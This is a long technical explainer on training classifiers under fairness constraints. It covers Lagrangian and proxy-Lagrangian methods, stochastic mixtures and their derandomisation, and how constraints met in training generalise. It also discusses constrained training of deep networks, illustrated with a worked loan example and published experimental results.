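Cotter and colleagues prove their theorem for two kinds of training. In the first, the model player uses an oracle, a routine that gets within a fixed distance of the true minimum in every round, whatever the shape of the function. The reductions method for fair classification is based on a very similar game and also assumes such a routine. In the second, the model player uses ordinary gradient descent, but the objective and the proxies must be convex, as they are for a linear model with the hinge. In both cases, the true constraints can have any shape.

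A neural network trained by gradient descent fits neither description, and Cotter and colleagues offer "no guarantees" for that case. The bound on the error no longer applies, because it requires low regret from the model player, which gradient descent on a non-convex function can't ensure. The bound on the violations requires low regret only from the multiplier player, whose regret stays low whatever models training produces. But this bound has λ̄₁ in its denominator, and λ̄₁ can now approach zero. If training never finds a model that meets the limits, nearly all the weight stays on the constraints, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

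Because the theory doesn't cover neural networks, a developer may question whether swap regret is worth using. The simpler option keeps one ordinary multiplier per constraint and raises or lowers it by the true violation, as in the loan example, while the model player still uses the hinge. TFCO offers this as its Lagrangian optimiser, although Google Research recommends the proxy-Lagrangian optimiser for problems with proxy constraints. In the tests on seven datasets, the simpler version usually had slightly smaller test violations and slightly higher error. It was clearly worse on one dataset, where the task was to predict whether a search query called for a map. Cotter and colleagues concluded that their experiments didn't justify the extra complexity of swap regret.

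The simpler version had no convergence proof until Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019) gave one for convex objectives and proxies in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*. Its bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/T^¼, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four times as many. The bound also compares the model's error only with that of models that satisfy the proxies.

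Their main aim was to handle goals that are not weighted sums of rates, such as equal precision. The lender's precision is 57/70 = 81% in group A and 21/30 = 70% in group B, and the model affects both the numerator and denominator of each fraction. A minimum for one group is still easy to express, because a precision of at least 80% means that the number of approved repayers is at least 0.8 times the number of approvals. The difference between two such fractions cannot be rearranged this way.

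Narasimhan and colleagues add a third player, which chooses a stand-in number for each rate. The fractions are calculated from these numbers instead of the rates, and extra constraints tie each number to its rate, so the model player still optimises a weighted sum of rates. The guarantees cover convex functions of rates, such as one based on the geometric mean of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. For differences between fractions, including equal precision, the method is a heuristic and may not reach an equilibrium. TFCO creates the extra variables automatically, so a user could easily miss that the guarantees no longer apply.

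### Shrinking the mixture

A training run can leave behind hundreds of saved models, and a lender would not want to store and audit them all. Many are also poor, especially those from early rounds. Cotter and colleagues therefore add a second phase, which they call shrinking. The program measures the error and the true violations of each saved model θ₁ to θ_T, then looks for the best probabilities p₁ to p_T with which to draw them:

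minimise p₁g₀(θ₁) + … + p_T g₀(θ_T)

subject to p₁gᵢ(θ₁) + … + p_T gᵢ(θ_T) ≤ ε for every constraint i

The probabilities must add up to 1, and ε is the smallest tolerance for which a solution exists, ideally zero. This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly, and it always has a solution at a corner of the permitted region. At a corner, the number of models with a probability above zero is at most one more than the number of constraints that hold with equality. The lender therefore needs at most m + 1 models for m constraints.

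The lender has one constraint and two models to mix. If it draws the current rule with probability p, the expected gap is 33.7p + 1.3(1 − p) points, which equals 5 when p is 11.4%, leaving 88.6% for the other model. The expected error is then 24.7%, or about 49.3 mistakes per 200 applicants. These probabilities match the oscillation, in which the current rule turned up about once in every nine rounds. No other mixture that meets the limit has a lower expected error, because the lowest possible value of L at a multiplier of 0.0925 is also 24.7%, and no classifier that meets the limit can have an error below that value.

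In the census experiment, shrinking cut 100 saved models to three and lowered the test error from 14.4% to 14.2%. The shrunk mixture can never be worse than the original on the data used to choose it. Choosing it this way also tends to put it exactly on the constraint's limit, with no margin for new applicants.

### Replacing the lottery with a single model

In the lender's mixture, the random choice of model affects only the 30 applicants in B's 0.4 row, because the two models agree on everyone else. Each of the 30 has an 88.6% chance of getting a loan. Someone who is turned down could apply again the next day, and the chance of being refused both times is only 1.3%.

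*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) lists several objections to random decisions. If a spam filter catches each copy of a junk message with 99% probability, a spammer who sends 100 copies has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Random decisions are also hard to test and debug, and two identical applicants can get different answers. The paper acknowledges that people accept some lotteries as fair, but a bank would probably struggle to explain one to a customer it had turned down.

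The simplest alternative is to keep the best saved model. The companion paper ranks the models once by error and once by their worst violation, scores each model by the worse of its two ranks, and picks the model with the best score, breaking ties by lower error. This rule can pick a model that badly violates a constraint. The lender's two models each come first on one list and second on the other, so they tie, and the rule picks the current one, which has the lower error but a gap of 33.7 points. A lender with a firm limit should first discard every model that breaks it and then compare the errors of the rest.

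That leaves the model with a 1.3-point gap and 50 mistakes per 200 applicants. The lottery would prevent less than one mistake, so it hardly seems worthwhile.

The results on seven datasets also supported using a single model, provided it was the best saved model rather than simply the last. With the proxy-Lagrangian, the best model was never worse than the shrunk mixture on both test error and test violation at once. The last model was worse than the best on both measures for four of the seven datasets. Google Research's guide, however, says that users can often ignore the problem, and that the last model is fine when the objective and proxies are convex.

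A single model does less well when there are many constraints. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* trained classifiers to give a protected group nearly the same TPR as the whole population at four different false positive rates, which took 24 constraints. The mixtures violated these much less than the best saved models did. For such cases, Cotter and colleagues compared three ways of turning a mixture into a fixed rule:

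- Thresholding approves everyone whom the mixture would approve more than half the time.
- Hashing turns each applicant's details into a number that looks random but never changes, and approves the applicant if the mixture's approval probability is at least that number.
- Variable binning sorts similar applicants into clusters, then divides each cluster into slices and assigns each slice to one of the models, in proportion to the mixture's probabilities.

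For the lender, thresholding approves all 30 applicants in B's 0.4 row, which gives the same single model as before. Hashing would approve about 27 of the 30, and each applicant would get the same answer every time they applied. Thresholding can fail badly elsewhere. If a mixture approved every applicant with a probability of 51%, thresholding would approve all of them instead of about half.

Hashing works only if the 30 applicants differ in some recorded detail. If the lender knows only their group and score, they all get the same number and the same answer, and B's TPR ends up at least 3.7 points away from the mixture's. Cotter and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed rule cannot approximate a mixture well if many identical cases face a highly random decision. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that in such cases a stochastic classifier can outperform every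 deterministic one. It also finds that randomising at a single threshold is enough for measures based on counts of correct and incorrect decisions, without a mixture of whole models.

In the test with 24 constraints, hashing and variable binning stayed close to the mixtures on all six datasets, while thresholding did poorly on three. On the law student dataset, thresholding shifted the fairness measure by 11 points on test data, compared with 3 for hashing and 2 for variable binning. Variable binning was less reliable on a second task, which required a model's numerical predictions to be distributed similarly in both groups. On Wikipedia comments, it shifted the measure by 18 points, compared with 1 for hashing.

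Hashing can also be unfair, because two applicants who differ only in a digit of their postcode may get opposite decisions, and the rejected applicant could change some trivial detail and try again. Larger clusters reduce this problem but make the group rates less accurate. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) examines whether one procedure can preserve the group rates and also treat similar people alike.

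*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) proposes fixing the multipliers at their average over training and minimising the loss once more. This gives a single model, which may be less accurate or mildly violate the constraints. In the loan example, the average settles near 0.0925, where the two models tie, so a tiny difference in the multiplier would decide whether the gap was 1.3 or 33.7 points. The method seems better suited to problems where a tiny change in the multiplier does not switch between two such different models.

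## Do constraints met in training hold on new data?

The lender's best single model has a gap of 1.3 points on 200 people whose outcomes the lender already knew. That is well inside the 5-point limit, but the limit is meant to protect future applicants.

Suppose the model's true TPRs are exactly the measured ones, 90.5% in A and 89.2% in B. A new batch of 200 applicants would contain about 63 repayers from A and 37 from B. With so few people, the gap measured in the new batch has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the chance that it exceeds 5 points is about 28%, even though neither the model nor the population has changed. For the same reason, the lender can't be confident that the true gap is below 5 points just because the measured gap was 1.3 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 8,000 applicants in the same proportions.

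Overfitting, as well as chance, can cause a constraint met in training to fail on new data. The lender's model has only a few decisions to adjust, but a flexible model can meet a limit by fitting quirks of the people in the training data, much as it can memorise their outcomes. A safety margin or a larger sample helps against chance, but overfitting also calls for checking the constraint on data that the model did not learn from.

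### The first test on census data

In the census experiment from *Two-Player Games*, described in the previous section, Cotter and colleagues trained and tuned their models on 32,561 records and tested them on another 16,281. They required each of four groups to have a TPR of at least 95% of the overall TPR. The table shows results for the group that was furthest below this target without constraints.

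| Training method | Test error | Black people's TPR relative to overall, training | The same, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both players, all 100 saved models | 16.3% | 121% | 126% |
| Hinge for both players, shrunk to 3 models | 15.5% | 105% | 111% |
| True counts for the multipliers, all 100 saved models | 14.4% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| True counts for the multipliers, shrunk to 3 models | 14.2% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

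With true counts, the shrunk mixture met all four limits on the training data but narrowly missed two on the test data, including the limit for women. The versions that used the hinge for both players met every limit on both sets of data, because they had overshot the limits by enough to absorb a small slip. This unintended safety margin lowered accuracy by one to two points.

### Seven datasets

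The experiments in the companion paper are a much larger test, covering seven datasets with 4,320 to 1.28 million training examples each. On each dataset, Cotter and colleagues compared an unconstrained model with twelve constrained variants. The variants paired each of three ways of running the game (the hinge for both players, true counts with swap regret, and true counts with ordinary multipliers) with each of four ways of choosing the final classifier (all saved models, the shrunk mixture, the best model and the last one).

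Researchers often plot test results for many settings and show the best combinations of error and constraint violation. A developer can't choose settings that way, because the test data represent people who have not applied yet. Cotter and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to choose one setting for each variant before looking at the test results.

The table compares the unconstrained model with the shrunk mixture from the proxy-Lagrangian, the variant with the strongest theoretical support. Violations are for the worst-violated constraint, in percentage points.

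| Dataset and number of training examples | Limits | Test error, unconstrained | Test error, constrained | Test violation, unconstrained | Test violation, constrained | Training violation, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 4,320 | 4, equal opportunity | 31.1% | 31.7% | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Business Entity, 11,560 | 19, mostly minimum TPRs | 15.2% | 19.8% | 23.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Bank Marketing, 31,647 | 5, demographic parity by age | 9.4% | 9.5% | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
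| Adult (census income), 34,189 | 4, equal opportunity | 14.3% | 14.3% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Map Intent, 420,000 | 10, not worse off by region | 31.0% | 30.0% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Filtering, 1,282,532 | 11, churn | 27.6% | 32.4% | 32.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Constrained training reduced the worst test violation on five of these six datasets, often by a lot. In training, the constrained classifier met every limit to within 0.05 points on all the datasets except Adult. On the test data, it broke at least one limit on all six, so a developer who reported only the training figures would have wrongly claimed full compliance on five of them.

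The constraints lowered accuracy by less than one point on COMPAS, Bank Marketing and Adult, and by almost five points on Business Entity and Filtering, where the unconstrained models had been furthest from meeting the constraints. On Map Intent, the constrained classifier made fewer errors than the unconstrained one on both training and test data. Adding constraints can't lower the best achievable training error, so the unconstrained run must not have reached it.

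The seventh dataset was for a Google system that had to decide which search results for local businesses were worth showing. Its training labels were unreliable, but experts had carefully labelled another 1,814 examples. A model trained on those alone had an error rate of 39.3% on the larger test set, compared with 35.4% for a model trained on the unreliable labels. Cotter and colleagues trained on the unreliable labels and required at least 67% accuracy on the expert ones. The shrunk mixture met that requirement with a test error of 35.6%. They checked the requirement only on the expert examples used in training, so this result doesn't show whether it would hold on new ones.

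### Why the census limit failed the second time

On the Adult dataset, constrained training cut the worst training violation from 8.0 to 1.8 points but left the test violation unchanged at 5.6. Cotter and colleagues attribute this to the small number of Black people earning more than $50,000, with only 345 in the training data, 42 in the validation data and 179 in the test data.

Such small numbers also make the failure hard to measure. A TPR estimated from 179 people can have a standard error of up to 3.7 points, and one estimated from 42 people up to 7.7. The validation data were therefore little help in choosing settings for this group, and the test violation of 5.6 points could easily be several points too high or too low. The earlier experiment used the same census data, split differently between training and testing, with almost the same limits, and it missed its target for Black people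 by only 0.1 points. Neither result is strong evidence on its own.

Another variant, which used ordinary multipliers and the best saved model, did meet the limits on Adult. Its test error was again 14.3%, and its worst-off group was 0.15 points inside its limit. Its margin shrank by 3.6 points between training and testing, almost as much as the failed mixture's 3.8, but it had started with 3.7 points to spare. The margin was unplanned, and with twelve variants to choose from after testing, one or two were likely to look good by chance.

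Business Entity had the largest increase in constraint violation from training to test data. The task was to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same business, and the model needed a TPR of at least 95% in each of 16 countries, some of which had very little data. With 19 constraints in total, the worst violation is the largest of 19 noisy measurements, so it tends to look bad even if each constraint holds on average. Using the hinge for both players reduced the test violation from 9.0 points to 2.8 but raised the error from 19.8% to 25.4%.

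### A stricter limit, or more data behind it

Cotter and colleagues advise practitioners to "plan to overfit the constraints" by setting a stricter limit in training than they actually need, especially when the constraint relies on few examples. A lender that needs a gap below 5 points might train for 3. They don't say how much stricter the training limit should be.

Based on the same experiments, the researchers preferred the best saved model to the last one and called the comparison between true counts and the hinge inconclusive on test data. The paper's closing section is more favourable to true counts, but the results support the more cautious conclusion. True counts clearly won on Map Intent, where the shrunk hinge mixture had both a higher error (31.2%) and a larger violation (3.1 points). On Business Entity, the choice depends on how much error a developer would accept for a smaller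 violation.

A developer can also use a separate dataset for the constraint, as the TFCO team did when it measured false positive rates on a rebalanced set of Wikipedia comments. Only 1.3% of the original comments mention a term related to sexuality, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 130 such comments, and fewer harmless ones. A false positive rate based on so few comments could be off by five points or more.

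Rebalancing the topics is safe for a limit on the false positive rate within a topic, because that rate doesn't depend on how common the topic is. But it would distort a limit that compares each topic's rate with the rate for all comments, because the overall rate changes with the mix of topics.

### Setting the multipliers on held-out data

More data and stricter limits don't stop a flexible model from overfitting a constraint. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by giving the two players different data. Developers already choose settings such as the learning rate on validation data, because choosing them on the training data would favour overfitting. The paper treats the Lagrange multipliers as settings too, so the player that controls them uses validation data.

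The procedure changes the game from the previous section only slightly. The model player adjusts the parameters using one half of the data, and the multiplier player counts violations on the other half. If the model meets a constraint only by memorising the first half, it violates the constraint on the second, and the multiplier rises.

With this split, the guarantee on the constraints doesn't get weaker as the model gets larger. Suppose the multiplier player can choose from only 100 combinations of weights. The training half alone determines which model each combination produces, so there are 100 candidate models before anyone looks at the held-out half, whether each has ten parameters or ten million. With so few candidates, the held-out data is unlikely to give a badly misleading estimate of the constraint violation for any of them.

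In reality the weights can vary continuously, so the proof covers the possible combinations with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows with the number of constraints m, but has nothing to do with the number of model parameters. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between a model's violation on n held-out examples and its violation in the population is below

B × √[(m × ln(10C/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2n]

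Here B is the range of values that one example can contribute to a constraint, C is the largest possible loss on one example, and ε measures how precisely the players solve the game. With one constraint, B = C = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the bound is 7.3 points for 1,000 held-out examples and 0.7 points for 100,000. The bound is looser for constraints on small groups, because each member counts for more, so B is larger.

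This bound only ensures that the held-out violation is a good estimate of the true one. It doesn't ensure that training can bring the held-out violation close to zero. The paper's condition for that still depends on the model's complexity, as does the bound on the error. The proofs also assume either an oracle that nearly minimises any function or strongly convex losses. In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used simpler algorithms that don't have these guarantees.

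The first test of the method used simulated data designed to encourage overfitting and required a true positive rate of at least 97%. Using separate data brought the models closer to this minimum on test examples but slightly reduced accuracy. The benefit was smallest for linear models and largest for a network with 100 hidden units.

The next experiments used four real datasets, with results averaged over 100 random splits. The comparison method used all the training data for both players, so each method had the same examples. The table gives test error and the worst test violation in points for the proxy-Lagrangian.

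| Dataset and model | Unconstrained | Same data for both players | Separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, linear | 14.2%, 30.0 | 17.3%, 2.2 | 19.9%, −0.8 |
| Business Entity, look-up tables | 15.6%, 27.8 | 22.2%, 7.3 | 22.1%, 7.2 |
| Adult, neural network | 15.6%, 7.5 | 15.6%, 1.1 | 16.9%, 0.5 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 35.3%, 4.6 | 35.3%, 3.8 | 37.8%, 0.4 |

Fitting the model on one half of the data and enforcing the constraints on the other reduced violations on three datasets but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 points, partly because the model was fitted on only half the data. On Business Entity, the method made almost no difference, apparently because training couldn't meet the constraints even on the half used to enforce them, where the worst violation was 4.0 points.

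COMPAS is the clearest case of overfitting. Cotter and colleagues deliberately used a larger network than the task needed, and without constraints its error was 21.6% on the training data and 35.3% on the test data. Its worst violation was only 0.4 points in training, so the multipliers had little to correct, but it was 4.6 points on the test data. Only the held-out half had a violation that training could act on. The problem is most extreme in networks that fit their training data perfectly.

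The experiment did not test the simple alternative of keeping all the data for both players and setting a stricter limit. On Communities and Crime, for instance, a linear model trained on all the data exceeded its limits by 2.2 points on average. Tightening the limits by that much might have reduced accuracy by less than the 2.6 points lost by splitting the data.

### A limit that holds half the time

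*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) shows that models from ordinary constrained training break their limit on new data about half the time, even when the average violation is near zero.

When meeting a constraint reduces accuracy, training stops right at the limit, as measured in the training sample. The true value differs from the measured one by a random error, which in a large sample is about equally likely to be positive or negative. For example, the lender's shrunk mixture has an expected gap of exactly 5 points among the 200 known applicants, so the true gap is about as likely to be above 5 points as below.

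As the number of examples n grows, the typical size of a violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many examples halve it, but the chance of a violation stays near one half. A violation is more likely when there are several constraints. If four constraints all bind and their errors are independent, the chance that all four hold is about one in 16. That chance is higher if the errors tend to move together.

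The obvious remedy is a margin large enough to cover the worst possible measurement error for any model that training might produce. Xue and colleagues consider this too conservative, since most models don't need so large a margin. A better version adapts to the model:

measured violation + z × (standard error of the violation) ≤ 0

The user sets z to the normal quantile for how often the limit should hold, such as 1.645 for 95%. This margin is hard to train with because the standard error changes with the model and can make a convex constraint non-convex.

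Xue and colleagues obtain nearly the same margin in a form that can be used during training. Training examples normally have equal weights, but their method requires the constraint to hold for every nearby choice of weights as well. "Nearby" means that the squared relative changes in the weights add up to at most z², which is 2.71 for 95% confidence. When a constraint's value varies a lot from person to person, small changes in the weights can change its average a lot, so the model needs a larger margin. The worst case has a formula with only two extra numbers to optimise, and the user doesn't have to estimate a standard error separately. For rates, they use proxy constraints, as TFCO does.

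Such a margin can be hard to meet with little data, as in the loan example. For the model with a 1.3-point gap, 1.645 standard errors come to 10.4 points, about twice the 5-point limit. To be 95% sure of a gap below 5 points, the lender would need a model whose measured TPR was at least 5 points higher in B than in A. Of the three trained models, only the one with a 17.8-point gap in B's favour qualifies, and it has an error rate of 27%. With about 1,600 applicants in the same proportions, the margin would fall to 3.7 points and the model with a 1.3-point gap would pass.

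Xue and colleagues tested their method on the census data, using logistic regression and demographic parity between men and women, with permitted gaps of 1 to 5 points. They treated the full dataset as the population, so they knew the true gap, and drew 100 random training samples from it. Ordinary constrained training met the limit about half the time, as the theory predicts. The calibrated versions, designed to meet it 60%, 75%, 90% and 95% of the time, did so about that often. Going from the ordinary constraint to the 95% version raised the error rate by about two points. Limits on false positive rates gave similar results, but the frequencies were further from their targets. On a dataset of credit card defaults, where the groups were people with a graduate degree and everyone else, the calibrated method again met its targets with a slight increase in error.

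They also tried the two-dataset method, and found that on the census data it only "marginally improves" how often demographic parity holds. Its error rate also varied more between samples. These findings are compatible with the earlier results because the two papers measured different things. Cotter and colleagues reported the worst violation averaged over 100 splits, which can be near zero even when many individual splits violate the constraint. Holding out data removes the bias from overfitting, but training still stops at the constraint's limit, as measured on the held-out half. That measurement is noisier than one on the full dataset because it uses less data. Logistic regression also overfits much less than the networks for which Cotter and colleagues found the largest benefit.

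For a simple model, a calibrated margin seems the better choice because the user can set the probability directly and use all the data to fit the model. However, the guarantee is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large sample. In a simulated stock-control problem with 30, 300 and 3,000 observations, the frequencies approached their targets only as the sample grew. With several constraints, the user must also estimate how their errors are correlated to control the chance that all of them hold. Like the two-dataset method, a calibrated margin also requires new applicants to come from the same population as the training data.

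The proof also requires smooth functions, a single best solution and a training procedure that gets close to it. Rates are based on counts of decisions, which aren't smooth, so the evidence for them comes from the experiments. The fairness experiments all used logistic regression. A neural network generally has many equally good solutions, and a network that fits its training data almost perfectly may show no violation on that data for a margin to correct.

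## Does constrained training work for deep networks?

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a neural network large enough to memorise all 200 known applicants. The network approves every repayer and refuses every defaulter, so both groups have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%. The TPR gap is zero, which is within the 5-point limit, so the Lagrange multiplier stays at its starting value of zero and training proceeds as it would without the constraint.

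Results differ for new applicants. If the network gives each one the outcome of some memorised applicant with the same group and score, it approves 90% of applicants at a score of 0.9, 60% at 0.6, 40% at 0.4 and 10% at 0.1.

| | Group A, training | Group B, training | Group A, new | Group B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 100% | 100% | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| FPR | 0% | 0% | 36.5% | 26.2% |
| Approval rate | 63% | 37% | 63% | 37% |

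On new applicants, the TPR gap is 23.2 points and the network misclassifies 30% of cases. A limit on the FPR gap or a minimum accuracy for each group would also have had no effect during training. A demographic parity constraint would have had an effect, because even a network that classifies everyone correctly approves 63% of A and 37% of B, and this 26-point gap makes the multiplier rise.

Many modern networks have enough parameters to come close to this extreme. (It is also a problem for reweighting, because example weights matter less once a network fits every example.)

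### Penalties on X-rays and faces

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of fairness training on large networks. The two tasks were detecting five conditions in chest X-rays and recognising faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. To seek equal performance for men and women, the researchers added penalties with fixed coefficients to the training loss. They therefore did not test TFCO's multipliers, but a penalty also has no effect when the gap between men and women on the training data is zero.

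For the X-rays, they measured the AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The table gives the AUC gap between men and women, in points, averaged over the five conditions.

| Penalty | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Difference in average loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Equalised odds | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
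| Demographic parity | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that a penalty can leave a network less fair than having none. The test column fits that conclusion but rests on only 234 images. On the validation set of about 44,700 images, the gap was around one point or less with or without a penalty, which suggests that there was little unfairness to correct, at least by this measure. AUC is also an odd measure for the demographic parity penalty, which targets the share of positive predictions rather than how well the network ranks images.

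The face recognition results are clearer. Without a penalty, the smaller of two networks recognised 97.7% of men's training photos and 94.7% of women's. On photos of 1,000 new people, the figures were 93.2% and 88.6%. A small penalty on the difference in loss removed the training gap and lowered training accuracy by about 16 points, but the gap on new people only fell from 4.6 points to 4.3. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty clearly changed the network, even though its effect on the gap barely carried over to new people.

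Another method trained the network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. In a larger network, this cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photos of people in the training data, but raised it from 4.2 to 8.1 on people who weren't in it. Randomly swapping the identity labels on 30% of men's training photos, a much cruder method, did better. It narrowed the smaller network's test gap to 3.0 points, with men losing 0.8 points of accuracy and women gaining 0.8.

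The researchers also tried applying the penalties to held-out images. On the X-rays, the average test gap grew to between 5.4 and 9.1 points. On faces, it shrank from 4.8 to 4.3 points with a small penalty and grew to 6.0 with a larger one. This approach used the held-out images to adjust the network's own parameters, whereas the two-dataset method from the previous section uses held-out data only to set the multipliers. The network could therefore overfit the held-out images as well, so the failure is weak evidence about the two-dataset method.

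Reducing unfairness on one attribute can also increase it on another. The loss penalty reduced the gap between men and women for one lung condition from 8.8 points to 1.6, but differences between age groups widened. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. The evidence again comes from the small X-ray test set, but the general risk is plausible because a flexible network has many ways to satisfy a limit on the specified groups, some of which could widen gaps between other groups.

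### Switching the pressure back on

In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) observed the memorisation problem directly by training networks of different widths. They used MinDiff, a penalty in TensorFlow's fairness toolkit that pushes the network's outputs for the positive cases in two groups towards the same distribution. The task was to detect blond hair in CelebA photos. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and ordinary networks miss blond men far more often than they miss blond women.

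| Network width | Can fit all training data | Test error, without and with MinDiff | TPR gap, without and with MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 4.7%, 5.5% | 48.8, 37.1 points |
| 9 | No | 5.3%, 5.5% | 44.8, 42.4 points |
| 19 | Yes | 5.4%, 5.5% | 44.0, 41.3 points |
| 64 | Yes | 5.0%, 5.4% | 42.5, 41.6 points |

MinDiff helped the smallest network most and did almost nothing for the largest. In a large network, the training loss and the training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 steps, and learning stopped. The same pattern was stronger on a second dataset, which contains photos of birds against land or water.

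To keep the network from fitting every training example, Veldanda and colleagues tried stopping training early, penalising large parameters (weight decay), and "flooding", which reverses the direction of training whenever the loss falls below a chosen level. For a fair comparison, they set separate thresholds for men and women to bring each model's TPR gap to 10 points or less, then compared the errors. The widest network had an error of 5.8% without MinDiff and 6.1% with it. Adding early stopping or flooding to MinDiff reduced the error to 4.7%. On the bird photos, early stopping and weight decay worked well, but flooding helped little.

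These remedies look worth trying, but the blond-hair comparison has no run that uses early stopping or flooding without MinDiff, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the fairness penalty.

A shortage of group labels can cause a similar problem. *FRAPPE* (2023) reports a test of MinDiff on the Adult census data in which the penalty could use only 0.1% of the training records, a few dozen people, while the main loss used all of them. The FPR gap quickly vanished among those few people but kept growing on test data as training went on. A lender that knows the group of only a few past applicants could face the same problem even with a modest network.

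### TFCO's smile detector

TFCO's own tutorial for neural networks also uses CelebA, to detect smiles. In a version with printed results, TensorFlow (2020) trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Without a constraint, the network wrongly predicted a smile much more often for faces that annotators had not marked as "young". The tutorial then required an FPR of at most 5% for those faces and trained the same network further with TFCO's proxy-Lagrangian optimiser. The printed counts and accuracies give the following test results.

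| Faces | FPR before | FPR after | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Young" | 7.2% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 77.1% |
| Not "young" | 17.6% | 7.6% | 86.6% | 76.7% |
| All | 9.7% | 4.0% | 84.9% | 77.0% |

Accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 86.5%, and the FPR gap narrowed from 10.3 points to 4.7. The network exceeded its 5% limit by 2.6 points, which is too much to be due to chance with 2,358 unsmiling faces in the group.

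The improvement is also less impressive than it looks. The FPR fell by a similar proportion in both groups, so it remained more than twice as high for the faces not marked "young". The main change was that the network labelled fewer faces as smiling, and it missed about 2,300 real smiles instead of 1,500. Raising the original network's threshold might have had much the same effect without retraining. In the official version of the tutorial, which trains a separate constrained network from scratch, TensorFlow therefore advises comparing the two networks at thresholds of 0.5 for the unconstrained one and 0.22 for the constrained one, which give them about the same overall FPR.

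The tutorial shows that TFCO runs on a neural network and moves the constrained rate in the right direction. It doesn't test the memorisation problem, because the unconstrained network classified only about 86% of its training images correctly.

### Three algorithms on census data

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) wrote *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* on the premise that there is no standard, widely accepted method for such training. They also found no algorithm whose convergence proof covers the real problem, in which the loss and the constraints are both estimated from random batches and are neither convex nor smooth. So they implemented three recent algorithms that came close and compared their performance in practice.

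The first task was to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, as 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of everyone else did. The network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and did not take race as an input. The constraint kept the two groups' average losses within 0.005 of each other. Unlike a rate, the loss responds to small changes in the parameters, so the algorithms need no proxy constraint. However, equal losses don't guarantee equal TPRs.

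The algorithms enforce the constraint C(x) ≤ 0 on a network with parameters x and loss F(x) in different ways:

- **SSL-ALM**, a smoothed augmented Lagrangian method, keeps a multiplier y for each constraint and changes it in proportion to the violation in a random batch. The network then takes a gradient step to lower F(x) + yC(x) + (ρ/2)C(x)² + (μ/2)‖x − z‖². The squared constraint adds extra pressure, and the last term pulls the parameters towards z, a running average of their recent values. Extra variables convert each inequality into an equality. The benchmark also includes plain ALM, which omits the pull.
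- **Stochastic Ghost** keeps no multipliers from round to round. It looks for the step that best lowers the loss while a straight-line approximation of each constraint stays within a relaxed limit. It solves this small problem on four batches, some of random size, and combines the answers to remove the bias that batches introduce.
- **Stochastic Switching Subgradient** has no multipliers either. It measures the constraint on a batch, then takes a step to lower the loss if the constraint is within a tolerance, and a step to lower the constraint if it isn't. The tolerance shrinks over time.

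The table combines results from tuning on validation data with average test results over ten runs. "Independence" measures how far the groups' positive prediction rates are from their mean, and "separation" does the same for true positive and false positive rates. Both are in points, and lower is better.

| Method | Validation loss | Validation violation | Test error | Independence | Separation |
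|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.406 | 0.020 | 20.9% | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 | 21.1% | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.447 | 0.007 | 22.3% | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Plain ALM | 0.445 | 0.007 | 24.4% | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475 | 0.015 | 23.9% | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.567 | 0.003 | 21.2% | 10.3 | 16.8 |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. SSL-ALM reduced the separation score by almost a third and raised the error by 1.4 points, which is within the usual variation between runs. Plain ALM did best on independence, but its score for equal precision worsened from 6.1 to 22.1 on the test data. Stochastic Ghost was erratic and has the most settings to tune.

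Switching Subgradient had the smallest constraint violation but the worst fairness scores, worse even than the unconstrained network's. It had barely reduced the loss, which starts at about 0.7 in an untrained network, and its predictions clustered in the middle of the range. Two groups can have equal losses because the network's predictions are equally uncertain for both. This is a good reason to constrain the rates directly when they are what matters.

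The comparison with penalties is closer than the table suggests. Kliachkin and colleagues tuned the penalty weight to satisfy the constraint. With a weight of 1 instead of 3, the validation loss was 0.406, the same as without a penalty, and the violation was 0.010. SSL-ALM had a much higher loss and a slightly smaller violation.

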